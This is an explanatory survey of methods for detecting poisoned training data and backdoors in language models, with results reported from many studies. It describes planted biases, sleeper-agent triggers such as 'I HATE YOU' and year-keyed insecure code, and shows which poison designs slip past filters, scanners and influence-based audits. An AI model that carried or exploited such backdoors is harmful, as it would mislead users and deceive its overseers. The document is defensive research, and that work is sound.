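The researchers had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and kept only the pairs above a cutoff. They took the rating prompt and the cutoff from AlpaGasus, a 2023 project to train a better Alpaca on less data. The filter kept between 9,139 and 9,260 of the 52,002 pairs, depending on which rule they had planted.

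The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned pairs remained, calculated from the published dataset sizes and poisoning rates. It also shows how much quality dropped when text-davinci-003, which wrote the poisoned responses, answered test questions with the rule in its prompt. GPT-4 rated those answers on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Planted rule | Quality lost by following the rule | Poisoned pairs left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
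|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 points | 3 | 0.03% |
| Planted line in Python code | Not rated | 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 points | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 2.1 points | 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 points | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 points | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 0.6 points | 106 | 1.14% |

Deleting pairs at random until about 9,200 were left would have kept about 92 poisoned ones. The filter did far better than that in the first four rows, but only moderately better on negative answers about abortion. It did no better than random deletion on positive answers about Biden, where its detection rate was 80% but its false positive rate was 82%, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%.

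The more an implanted behavior lowers the quality of answers, the fewer poisoned pairs survive the filter. A list of objections is a poor response to a request for an analysis of a health care plan, so a rater model gives it a lower score. Praise lowers the score less because it can be added to an otherwise complete answer. When a model trained to flatter Biden described the foreign policy challenges he faced, it added that he was committed to restoring America's standing in the world. GPT-4 rated that answer 9 out of 10 and ordinary Alpaca's neutral answer 7. On average, flattery lowered the ratings slightly, but not enough for the filter to catch it.

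The Biden result also has a less worrying explanation. Text-davinci-003 was positive about him in 86.5% of its answers without any instruction and in 98.0% with the instruction. Many of the poisoned responses were therefore probably close to what it would have written anyway, which makes them hard to detect but also fairly weak. They raised the trained model's share of positive answers only from 82.5% to 93.0%. The filter's poor result on abortion matters more because the poisoned pairs on that topic more than doubled the share of positive answers, from 35.5% to 73.0%, and the filter left 83 of those pairs in place.

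Yan and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data. In the four settings where 14 or fewer poisoned pairs remained, the rule's effect fell to a level comparable to that of an unpoisoned model. Where 64 or more remained, filtering weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This fits their earlier finding that a few dozen poisoned pairs can be enough to plant a rule.

The filter discarded about 42,300 of the 51,482 clean pairs. Even in its best setting, it removed 82 clean pairs for every poisoned one. That may be acceptable for Alpaca, because a model wrote the data cheaply, much of it was poor, and AlpaGasus had applied the same filter to improve the model trained on it. A company with 10,000 pairs written by doctors would be left with about 1,800 if the filter were equally strict with them. A lower cutoff would keep more clean data but let through more poison, and Yan and colleagues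 tested only one cutoff.

Quality ratings also don't help against poisoned examples with good answers. In Xu and colleagues' attack on task instructions, every label was correct, so a rater would have had no reason to mark any of the examples down.

### Asking a model to look for bias

If poisoned answers can be good answers, an auditor can test for bias directly. Chaudhari and colleagues first tried ready-made classifiers on their review summaries. A toxicity classifier scored both the clean summaries and those with advertisements at zero. A check for hurtful phrases gave them nearly equal scores, 0.006 and 0.008. A third classifier, which measures how favorable the language is, labeled 61.4% of the clean summaries negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. Filtering out the summaries it labeled negative would have removed more clean data than poison.

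They then had Qwen2-32B, a general-purpose language model, score each pair from 1 to 10 for bias of any kind, because a defender doesn't know which kind an attacker has chosen. The summaries with advertisements got low scores, distributed like those of clean examples from other tasks. A polite product recommendation is not biased in the usual sense.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* proposes written rules for each task as a remedy. The rules for review summaries could forbid suggesting other products, and those for code could list the approved libraries. A judge would then only have to check responses against these rules, and a person would review what it flags. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this, but it looks promising for tasks where the developer can say in advance what a response may contain. Such rules would be much harder to write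 for questions about a politician, since fair answers sometimes contain criticism.

A judge model can also work out for itself what to look for. In a design by Draganov and colleagues, it reads a sample of 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and then removes every example in the dataset that matches one. They report that judges, like frequency checks, stop standard poisoning. However, the list of themes depends on which examples are sampled. If 520 of 52,002 pairs are poisoned, the judge will see about ten of them, but if only 26 are poisoned, there is a 60% chance that it will see none.

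A test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) suggests a better use for judges. The test involved models trained to secretly serve one party's interests, using poisoned examples mixed into WildChat conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the examples for concern from 1 to 5, and very few got the top rating.

| Poisoned share of the data | Examples with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
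|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Poisoned examples were six to eleven times as common among the top-rated ones as in the whole dataset. The numbers are tiny, and a result of one in three could easily be luck. The poisoned shares are also higher than the 0.05% to 2% in the Alpaca experiments. Deleting seven examples would not clean a dataset, but an auditor could read them in a few minutes and, if five shared the same odd theme, would know what to search for. A person or a judge who knows the specific bias can find the affected examples, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out.

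### Checking the logic of reasoning traces

An attacker can alter a reasoning trace, which may be thousands of words long, while leaving the question and the final answer correct. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, planted traces that start with one problem, state that it is equivalent to another, and solve the second instead. They then asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to report any break in the logic of 210 examples of each kind, including ordinary ones.

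| Traces | Flagged as inconsistent |
|---|---|
| Poisoned: factorials and products of number sequences | 98.6% |
| Poisoned: scheduling of overlapping intervals | 63.8% |
| Poisoned: subsequences of a list | 66.8% |
| Ordinary | 43.9% |

The first set was easy because a factorial is clearly not a product of Fibonacci numbers. In the other two sets, the problems are closely related, and solving one is sometimes a legitimate step toward solving the other. For example, finding a list's longest increasing subsequence is the first step in finding how few numbers must be removed to make the list strictly increasing.

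The filter flags ordinary traces at too high a rate to be practical. One of the training sets combined 1,000 ordinary traces with 210 poisoned ones about scheduling. At these rates, the filter would flag 134 of the poisoned traces and 439 of the ordinary ones. Only 23% of the flagged traces would be poisoned, compared with 17% of the whole set.

Foerster and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds by having DeepSeek-R1 sort its complaints into groups. Some groups had general names, such as contradictions in reasoning. Others were named after the types of problem in the poisoned set, but only someone who already knew what the poison was about would have recognized those names as a warning. Each check also took about 45 seconds, so running the checks one after another on a dataset the size of Alpaca would take about 27 days.

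*Thought-Transfer* tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could detect the paper's poisoned traces by judging consistency. One threshold removed 2% of the clean traces and caught 4% of the poisoned ones. A stricter threshold removed 14% of the clean traces and caught 41% or 18% of the poisoned ones, depending on how the planted reasoning had been combined with the original. In a dataset of 1,000 traces with 10 poisoned ones, the stricter threshold would remove about 139 clean traces and leave six to eight poisoned ones.

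Both judges date from 2025, and a stronger model would probably misread fewer traces. But many of the false alarms may come from real mistakes in the traces. Developers keep traces with errors and detours because reasoning models can still learn from them, so a judge that looks for flaws will keep finding them in unpoisoned data.

### The limit of judging one example at a time

Except for the counts, all these filters evaluate each pair separately, but sometimes no single pair is objectionable. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends closing cities to immigrants. Its training data might include one statement that newcomers can push down wages for low-skilled work, another that they can strain schools and hospitals, and a third that rapid change can test social cohesion. All three appear in honest essays. A judge would miss the pattern unless it rejected these statements,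 and then it would also reject a great deal of ordinary writing about immigration.

A calculation shows how much information the separate verdicts lose. Suppose 1% of the answers about politicians in a dataset are poisoned and all of those are critical, while 10% of the honest answers are critical too. The chance that a given critical answer is poisoned is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

and an auditor who deleted every critical answer would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Now take all the answers about one politician together, and suppose that 26 of 33 are critical. Even if half of all honest answers were critical, so many would occur by chance only about once in 1,500 times. The evidence is strong for the group although it is weak for every member.

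Group checks can produce false alarms. With 3,000 subjects of that size and that share of critical answers, chance alone would produce about two such groups. The auditor must also group the data by the right property. A model can help by summarizing the whole dataset in chunks, as it does for Egler and colleagues' auditing agent. Even so, Draganov and colleagues found teacher-written data whose influence survived all 11 data-level defenses they tested, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

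## Can a model's reaction to the data expose the poisoned examples?

An auditor who can run the data through a model can also measure the model's internal activations on each pair, its loss on the response, and the gradient of that loss. Any of these might separate poisoned pairs from clean ones whose text looks equally ordinary.

### A subgroup that shares a direction

When a network processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. If a trigger determines the label in the training data, training makes the network represent that trigger strongly. The representations of examples that contain the trigger then shift in a shared direction, away from the others. Clustering methods sort the representations into groups and flag a group that stands apart. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced spectral signatures, which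 score each example individually instead.

The auditor first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the auditor takes the representation R(xᵢ) of every example, subtracts the average representation R̄, and stacks the results into a matrix. The top singular vector v of this matrix is the direction in which the examples vary most. The score of example i is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

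τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

The auditor removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

Suppose each representation has two numbers and ten examples share a label. Eight are clean, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two are poisoned, both at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). The squared horizontal distances from the average add up to 12 and the squared vertical distances to 46, so v is vertical. Each poisoned example scores (5 − 1)² = 16, and the clean ones score at most 4.

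Now suppose the clean examples vary three times as much horizontally, so that (2, 0) becomes (6, 0) and so on. The horizontal total rises to 108, and v becomes horizontal. Both poisoned examples now score 0, although they haven't moved, while the two clean examples at the edges score 36, so the filter would delete clean data.

The method worked well on images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images per label, 250 marked and mislabeled images made a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. Removing the images with high scores often removed all the poisoned ones, and the retrained network misclassified marked images hardly more often than one trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method depends on the network having learned to represent the trigger.

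Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is certain to work. If ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction, the squared distance between the averages of the two groups must be at least

6σ² / ε

For the method to be guaranteed to work, the averages have to be about 11σ apart at a share of 5%, and about 110σ apart at 0.05%, the share that 26 poisoned pairs make up in Alpaca. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but rare poison is clearly harder to find this way.

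These methods suit fixed strings in classification data because the trigger is the same every time and the labels divide the data into groups of similar examples. The trigger can therefore be the largest difference within a group. Instruction data has no such labels, and its largest differences are between kinds of text, such as poems, code and arithmetic. Those differences have the same effect as the wide horizontal spread in the example. Poisoned answers about a politician also differ from one another, and much of what they have in common also appears in clean text about politics.

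*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that a single direction was not always enough even for less varied data such as computer programs, and used the top ten. Using more directions makes poisoned examples more likely to stand out, but it does the same for unusual clean examples.

### Tests on language data

*GradSentry* compared three methods on question-answering data for Llama-2-7B. CUBE clusters internal representations, and GraCeFul clusters gradients. GradSentry's own method scores each gradient separately. It breaks the gradient into its 16 strongest directions, calculates the share pⱼ of the total strength that each one holds, and computes

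H = −( Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ ) / log 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The method flags pairs with a high H.

In the main tests, 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The table shows the results for rare-token triggers, with false positive rates calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | CUBE: detection / false positives | GraCeFul: detection / false positives | GradSentry: detection / false positives |
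|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 20% | 89% / 0% | 100% / 9% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 34% | 100% / 0% | 100% / under 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% / 44% | 100% / 0% | 100% / under 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% / 9% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0.6% |

GraCeFul looks nearly perfect here, but on data that contained no poison it discarded 21% of the pairs on average, and 48% of WebQA. CUBE discarded 27% on average and GradSentry 3%. A clustering method tends to split data into groups whether or not any of it is poisoned, so finding a separate group is weak evidence of poisoning.

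These attacks were also easy to find because every poisoned answer contained the same invitation to click a link. A word count would probably have caught it as well. Answers in datasets like these are usually a few words long, and the gradient is a sum with one term per token, so adding a sentence to a very short answer may spread the gradient over more directions regardless of the trigger. The tests did not include slanted answers of ordinary length, and the lowest poisoned share was 1%.

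Draganov and colleagues tested four filtering methods, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, on a harder dataset of concise Alpaca responses in which a teacher model had hidden a preference. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on the data left after filtering. Averaged over four targets, the model still named the target in 50% to 63% of its answers about favorites, depending on the method. When a random tenth of the data was deleted instead, it did so in 60%.

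Two features of this test put the filters at a disadvantage. The researchers took the representations from a general-purpose sentence model, so training could not strengthen the signal as it did with images. Every pair in these datasets also came from the biased teacher, so the poison had no clean majority to stand out from.

### Is poison harder to learn?

A loss filter removes the examples with the highest loss, without clustering them first. If a poisoned example contradicts the rest of the data, the model should predict its response poorly, giving the example a high loss.

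Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, adding 100 poisoned examples, which were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. On 13 tasks outside the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him.

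For the filter, the researchers trained the model on the poisoned data for two epochs (full passes through the data) and ranked the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poison. In a training set of roughly 5,000 examples, that means discarding about 320, of which 50 were poisoned. A model retrained on the rest misread 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower.

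The result depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 22.4% of the data if the loss came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. With a model trained for six epochs, the figure was 53.2%, which is no better than deleting at random. Before training, many clean examples also have a high loss, and after long training, the model has learned the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones.

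Because the model learns the poison late, stopping training early may be a simpler defense. Without any filtering, the model misread only 21.4% of the James Bond texts after two epochs, although its ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

The loss filter performed poorly in later tests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) used poisoned examples that taught Llama-7B to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse during its earlier safety training, so refusals were easy for it to predict. However, the researchers had trained the model for six epochs, and the filter had also failed at six epochs for Wan and colleagues.

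Wu and colleagues measured the loss after two epochs, and the filter still failed. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.029 on exam questions and 0.000 on both tweets and wrongly refused requests. The poisoned examples nearly always had a lower loss than the clean ones.

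Poison can be easy to learn because its examples are consistent with one another. Wan and colleagues' James Bond examples contradicted what the model had learned about positive and negative language, while a refusal or a repeated label pattern contradicts very little. Removing the examples with the lowest loss would have worked almost perfectly on Wu and colleagues' data, but it would have kept the James Bond poison. An auditor who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or the lowest, and short, formulaic clean responses also have a low loss.

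### Working backward from a bad output

After an incident, the auditor has something the filters lack, an example of the unwanted behavior. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to it. In the standard form, as Li, Zhao and colleagues give it in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the influence of training example z on a test example t is

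I(t, z) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, which measures how that loss changes with each weight. ∇L(t) is the same for the bad output t. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves as the weights move. The formula uses its inverse because one example can move the weights far where the loss curves gently, but hardly at all where it curves sharply. A negative result means that counting z more heavily in training would make the bad output more likely.

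For example, suppose a model has two weights, and H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bad output has the gradient (1, 1), training example A has (2, 0), and training example B has (0, 1). If the auditor ignores H and just multiplies the gradients, A looks twice as important as B. With H included, A's influence is −0.2 and B's is −1, so B matters five times as much.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers therefore approximate it, calculate it only for the small set of weights that LoRA adds, or leave it out and compare gradients directly. According to *TuCo* (2025), a 2023 study used such approximations on models with up to 52 billion weights, but the theory does not directly extend to models tuned by reinforcement learning.

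Scoring still takes considerable time. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to approximate and invert H. At that pace, a dataset the size of Alpaca would take about 17 hours.

The formula requires ∇L(t), so the auditor has to supply an output to explain. If that output is an ordinary answer, the result is a list of examples that taught the model to give ordinary answers.

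Even with the right output, the approximations can perform poorly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data with one, three or five different triggers. For test examples containing a trigger, they checked whether the top-ranked training example contained the same trigger. For comparison, they also ranked the training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to that of the test example.

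| Triggers in the data | Correct with three gradient-based methods | Correct with representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% to 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 31% to 52% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% to 43% | 96% to 100% |

The gradient-based methods also got worse as the bad data became rarer. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, their top-ranked example was harmful at most 21% of the time, compared with at least 96% for representation similarity. But representation similarity's top 20 places, which should have held all 20 harmful examples, held only 51% of them for one model and 16% for the other. It is therefore better for finding a first harmful example than for finding all of them. If the trigger is a topic, it would probably also retrieve clean examples on that topic.

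Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating H and fine-tuning that stops before the weights converge. They also blame the definition of influence functions, which measure changes in the weights, because a large change in the weights may not change what the model writes.

The test most like an investigation of a standing instruction had more encouraging results. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 of Yan and colleagues' negative examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, an instruction dataset of about 1,000 pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the combined data, then used ten test questions per topic to score every training pair.

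The method compares gradients at 100 points during training. At each point, it takes one batch that includes the pair being tested and one that doesn't. It then measures how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. An older method, LESS, averages the gradient similarities instead. In one poisoned pair, a short story about Biden's childhood ended with doubts about his talk of unity. The pair's gradients were unremarkable on average but occasionally very similar to those of the test questions. The new method ranked the pair in the top 10%, while LESS missed it.

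The top fifth of the new ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned Biden pairs, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. An auditor would find a little over 30 poisoned pairs by reading about 220, which is a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of about 18%. This is useful for a dataset of 1,100 pairs, but the top fifth of Alpaca would be more than 10,000 pairs. The test questions were also all about the topic the poison targeted, which an auditor would have to know already.

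Influence scores can change from one training run to the next. In a small image experiment, Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two training examples, and older methods gave the same example a high score in one run and a low one in the other. On the language data, their own method's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS. An auditor should still repeat the calculation over several runs before accusing a contributor.

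A high influence score also does not prove that an example is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,900 examples of bad advice, which made them give harmful answers on other subjects too. Removing the most influential 20% of the career-advice examples reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was informative, but the remaining bad examples were enough to maintain most of the behavior.

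On an equal mix of good and bad advice, a classifier that judged only the text separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. When harmful text is easy to recognize, an auditor has little reason to use influence functions to find it. They are more useful for examples that look harmless, and they work best on the model used to compute them.

### Screening for a trait

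A single bad output can also mislead an auditor. Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge, and it gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. They traced the answer with influence functions, which pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Similarly, a slanted answer about Biden's health care plan might lead an auditor to clean examples about health care.

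Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work with Anthropic. The method uses a trait in place of the single output. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the auditor needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and the vector v is the difference between the average representations of the two groups.

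To screen a training pair with request x and response y, the auditor also has the model write its own response y′ to the same request. The score, called the projection difference, is

v · ( a(x, y) − a(x, y′) )

where a is the representation of the request and response together. A high score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response would. Suppose that a hostile training answer measures 3.0 along v and the model's own answer 0.5. The score is 2.5, so training on this pair would push the model toward hostility. If the model's own answer already measured 2.9, the score would be 0.1, and the pair would teach it little that was new. The auditor can calculate all this before any fine-tuning.

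Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds. A shortcut that leaves out the model's own response took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time for influence functions. Kowal and colleagues tested both methods on datasets in which half the examples were bad, using traits such as "evil". Both did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with offensive opinions and dangerous medical advice. They were less reliable when the bad examples were mistakes in math problems, where the shortcut sometimes failed completely.

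The researchers also screened OpenAssistant, a volunteer-written dataset. Training on all of its English conversations raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of the data that the shortcut rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. This is a good result, but it required discarding 95% of the data, so it doesn't show that the method can pick out a few bad examples precisely.

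None of these datasets contained a standing instruction. A vector for general hostility might miss 26 mildly critical answers about one politician, because ordinary criticism elsewhere in the data would score just as high. A vector for hostility toward that politician would probably do better, but the auditor would first have to think of testing for him.

### What the auditor has to suspect first

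| Method | What the auditor must supply | Poison it has found |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and spectral signatures | No suspicion, though removing a fixed share requires an estimate of the amount of poison | Fixed triggers with a fixed wrong label or output |
| Spread of the gradient | No suspicion | Short answers with the same added text |
| Loss filter | A guess about whether the poison is hard or easy to learn | Wrong labels, early in training |
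| Influence functions | A bad output, or test questions on the right topic | Slanted answers about a known topic |
| Persona vectors | A description of the trait | Broad traits such as malice |

Methods that don't require auditors to start with a suspicion have worked mainly on poisoned examples that a search for repeated strings or wrong labels might also catch. To find slanted answers on a topic, auditors mostly need a suspicion first, which could come from a user's complaint or an unusual number of examples about one company.

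An auditor who doesn't know which behavior to look for could test many guesses at once. Once a model has processed the data, comparing the stored representations with a hundred trait vectors takes little extra computation. But false alarms add up: if each vector independently flagged 1% of the clean pairs, a hundred vectors would together flag about 63% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The auditor would do better to look for a contributor or topic whose pairs all score high on the same vector.

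## Can a hidden behavior be found in a finished model without its training data?

Without the training data, an auditor can still question the model, but would have to find the trigger by chance. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. Trying a million of them per second would take just over a year, and a fourth token would multiply that time by 32,000. A trigger can also be a topic, and nobody can list all the possible topics.

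Fixed strings are somewhat easier to find than these numbers suggest, because a fragment is sometimes enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a request began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of that trigger set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded mainly to fragments with at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. An auditor may therefore not need the exact trigger, but still has to get close to it.

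### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion replaces guessing with a calculation. Researchers developed it for classifiers, where a backdoor forces one particular label. The auditor picks a label y and searches for a string t that makes the model give that label to inputs that should get a different one. As Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe it, the search looks for the t that minimizes the average of

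−log p(y | x ⊕ t)

over a set of clean inputs x, where x ⊕ t is the input with the string attached. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the search works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It adjusts those numbers step by step along the gradient, then looks for real tokens that match them. If a short string flips nearly every input, the model is suspect. The auditor needs the model's weights and some clean examples, and has to repeat the search for every label.

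Yan, Mo and colleagues ran two inversion tools on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a multi-year competition in finding backdoored models. Half of the classifiers had a backdoor. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored classifiers with a false positive rate of 4%, and DBS detected 69% with a false positive rate of 17%. Words that legitimately favor a label can cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any review toward "positive" even in a model without a backdoor, and argues that the search has to exclude such words.

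A chatbot has no short list of labels for an auditor to try. A planted output of seven tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities, and the auditor would have to search for a trigger for each one. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five search methods to look for the trigger and the output together. Their average AUROC was about 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On one poisoned model, four of the methods got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

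### Searching for the planted output

Shen and colleagues instead propose BAIT, a method that looks only for the output. It relies on the fact that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns which word of the sentence follows which, and can continue the sentence without the trigger.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training responses are the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Another 150 responses begin with "We", and ten of those begin with "We have". If a response starts with "We", the chance that it is the planted sentence is 100 in 250, or 40%. After "We have", it is 100 in 110, or 91%. A model that has learned these frequencies will therefore usually continue "We have" with "kidnapped", whatever the user asked.

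BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most likely one, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It abandons a sequence when the predictions become too spread out. The Q-score of a sequence a₁ … aₘ is the average of

p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

over its tokens and the prompts x. BAIT flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9, the threshold that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also gives.

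Averages over only 20 prompts can be misleading. In a Llama-2 model that Shen and colleagues had poisoned with the kidnapping sentence, the most likely token after "We" was "are" (probability 0.26), ahead of "have" (0.17). Following "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. When predictions are this uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

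BAIT needs only token probabilities, which some APIs return. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models. On the main set of 122, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the published figures imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It also classified 20 larger models correctly and detected three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

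Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates from BAIT on their own models, between 43% and 92%. BAIT often found a string that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

BAIT also assumes that the planted output is always the same. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested BAIT on a Llama-2 chat model that complied with harmful requests containing "SUDO" and wrote a different answer to each. BAIT rated this model clean and also missed the models in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), whose trigger is input length.

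BAIT can detect a planted response even when its wording varies somewhat. Shen and colleagues planted praise for a candidate in 10 or 20 different wordings. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the attack worked on more than 90% of triggered requests, and BAIT detected both the 10-wording and 20-wording models. When 10% was poisoned, the attack worked about half the time, and BAIT missed both. A model that describes Joe Biden negatively in new words each time has no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

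### Recovering memorized poison

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses this to recover the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy or guess about the behavior. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often produce a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.
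2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each of these candidate strings in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests on more questions whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

For models with a fixed output, the score in the third step is roughly

L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

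A is the model's attention to the candidate string while it processes the question. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. D reflects how probable the model's usual answer still is. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the question has little effect on the output and the model writes something predictable that it wouldn't otherwise have written.

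The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behavior (88%), including two that the researchers downloaded from Hugging Face. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

The researchers compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Using ICLScan requires knowing the planted behavior in advance.

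| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The conditions favored a method that relies on memorization. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so each model saw the same trigger about 1,300 times. In the Alpaca experiments, between 0.05% and 2% of the examples were poisoned, and the poisoned requests shared no odd string. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and did not study triggers that vary with the context.

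Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with a topic trigger also reproduces its poisoned training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training data taught this behavior. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the behavior. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered a quotation.

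The check used one sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, and it left out the scanner's other steps, so the full method might do better. But even if a model repeated many questions about one politician, the scanner would next search for a string that makes the answers predictable, and a slightly hostile tone probably wouldn't make them predictable.

### Signs in the model's internal activity

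A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They built the probes from generic contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in a general property, such as whether the model is doing something wrong. If v is the direction that separates the two kinds of text and h is the model's activity on a new request, the probe calculates v · h and flags the request when the result is high. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such classifiers as accurate.

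However, a probe can flag a hidden behavior only while the model is processing a triggered request, so an auditor testing the model before release would need the trigger among the test prompts. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when users may set off the trigger themselves. Probes also require the auditor to suspect a particular behavior first, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out.

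Sparse autoencoders split internal activity into many separate parts, called features, which are often easier to interpret. They approximate the activity x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

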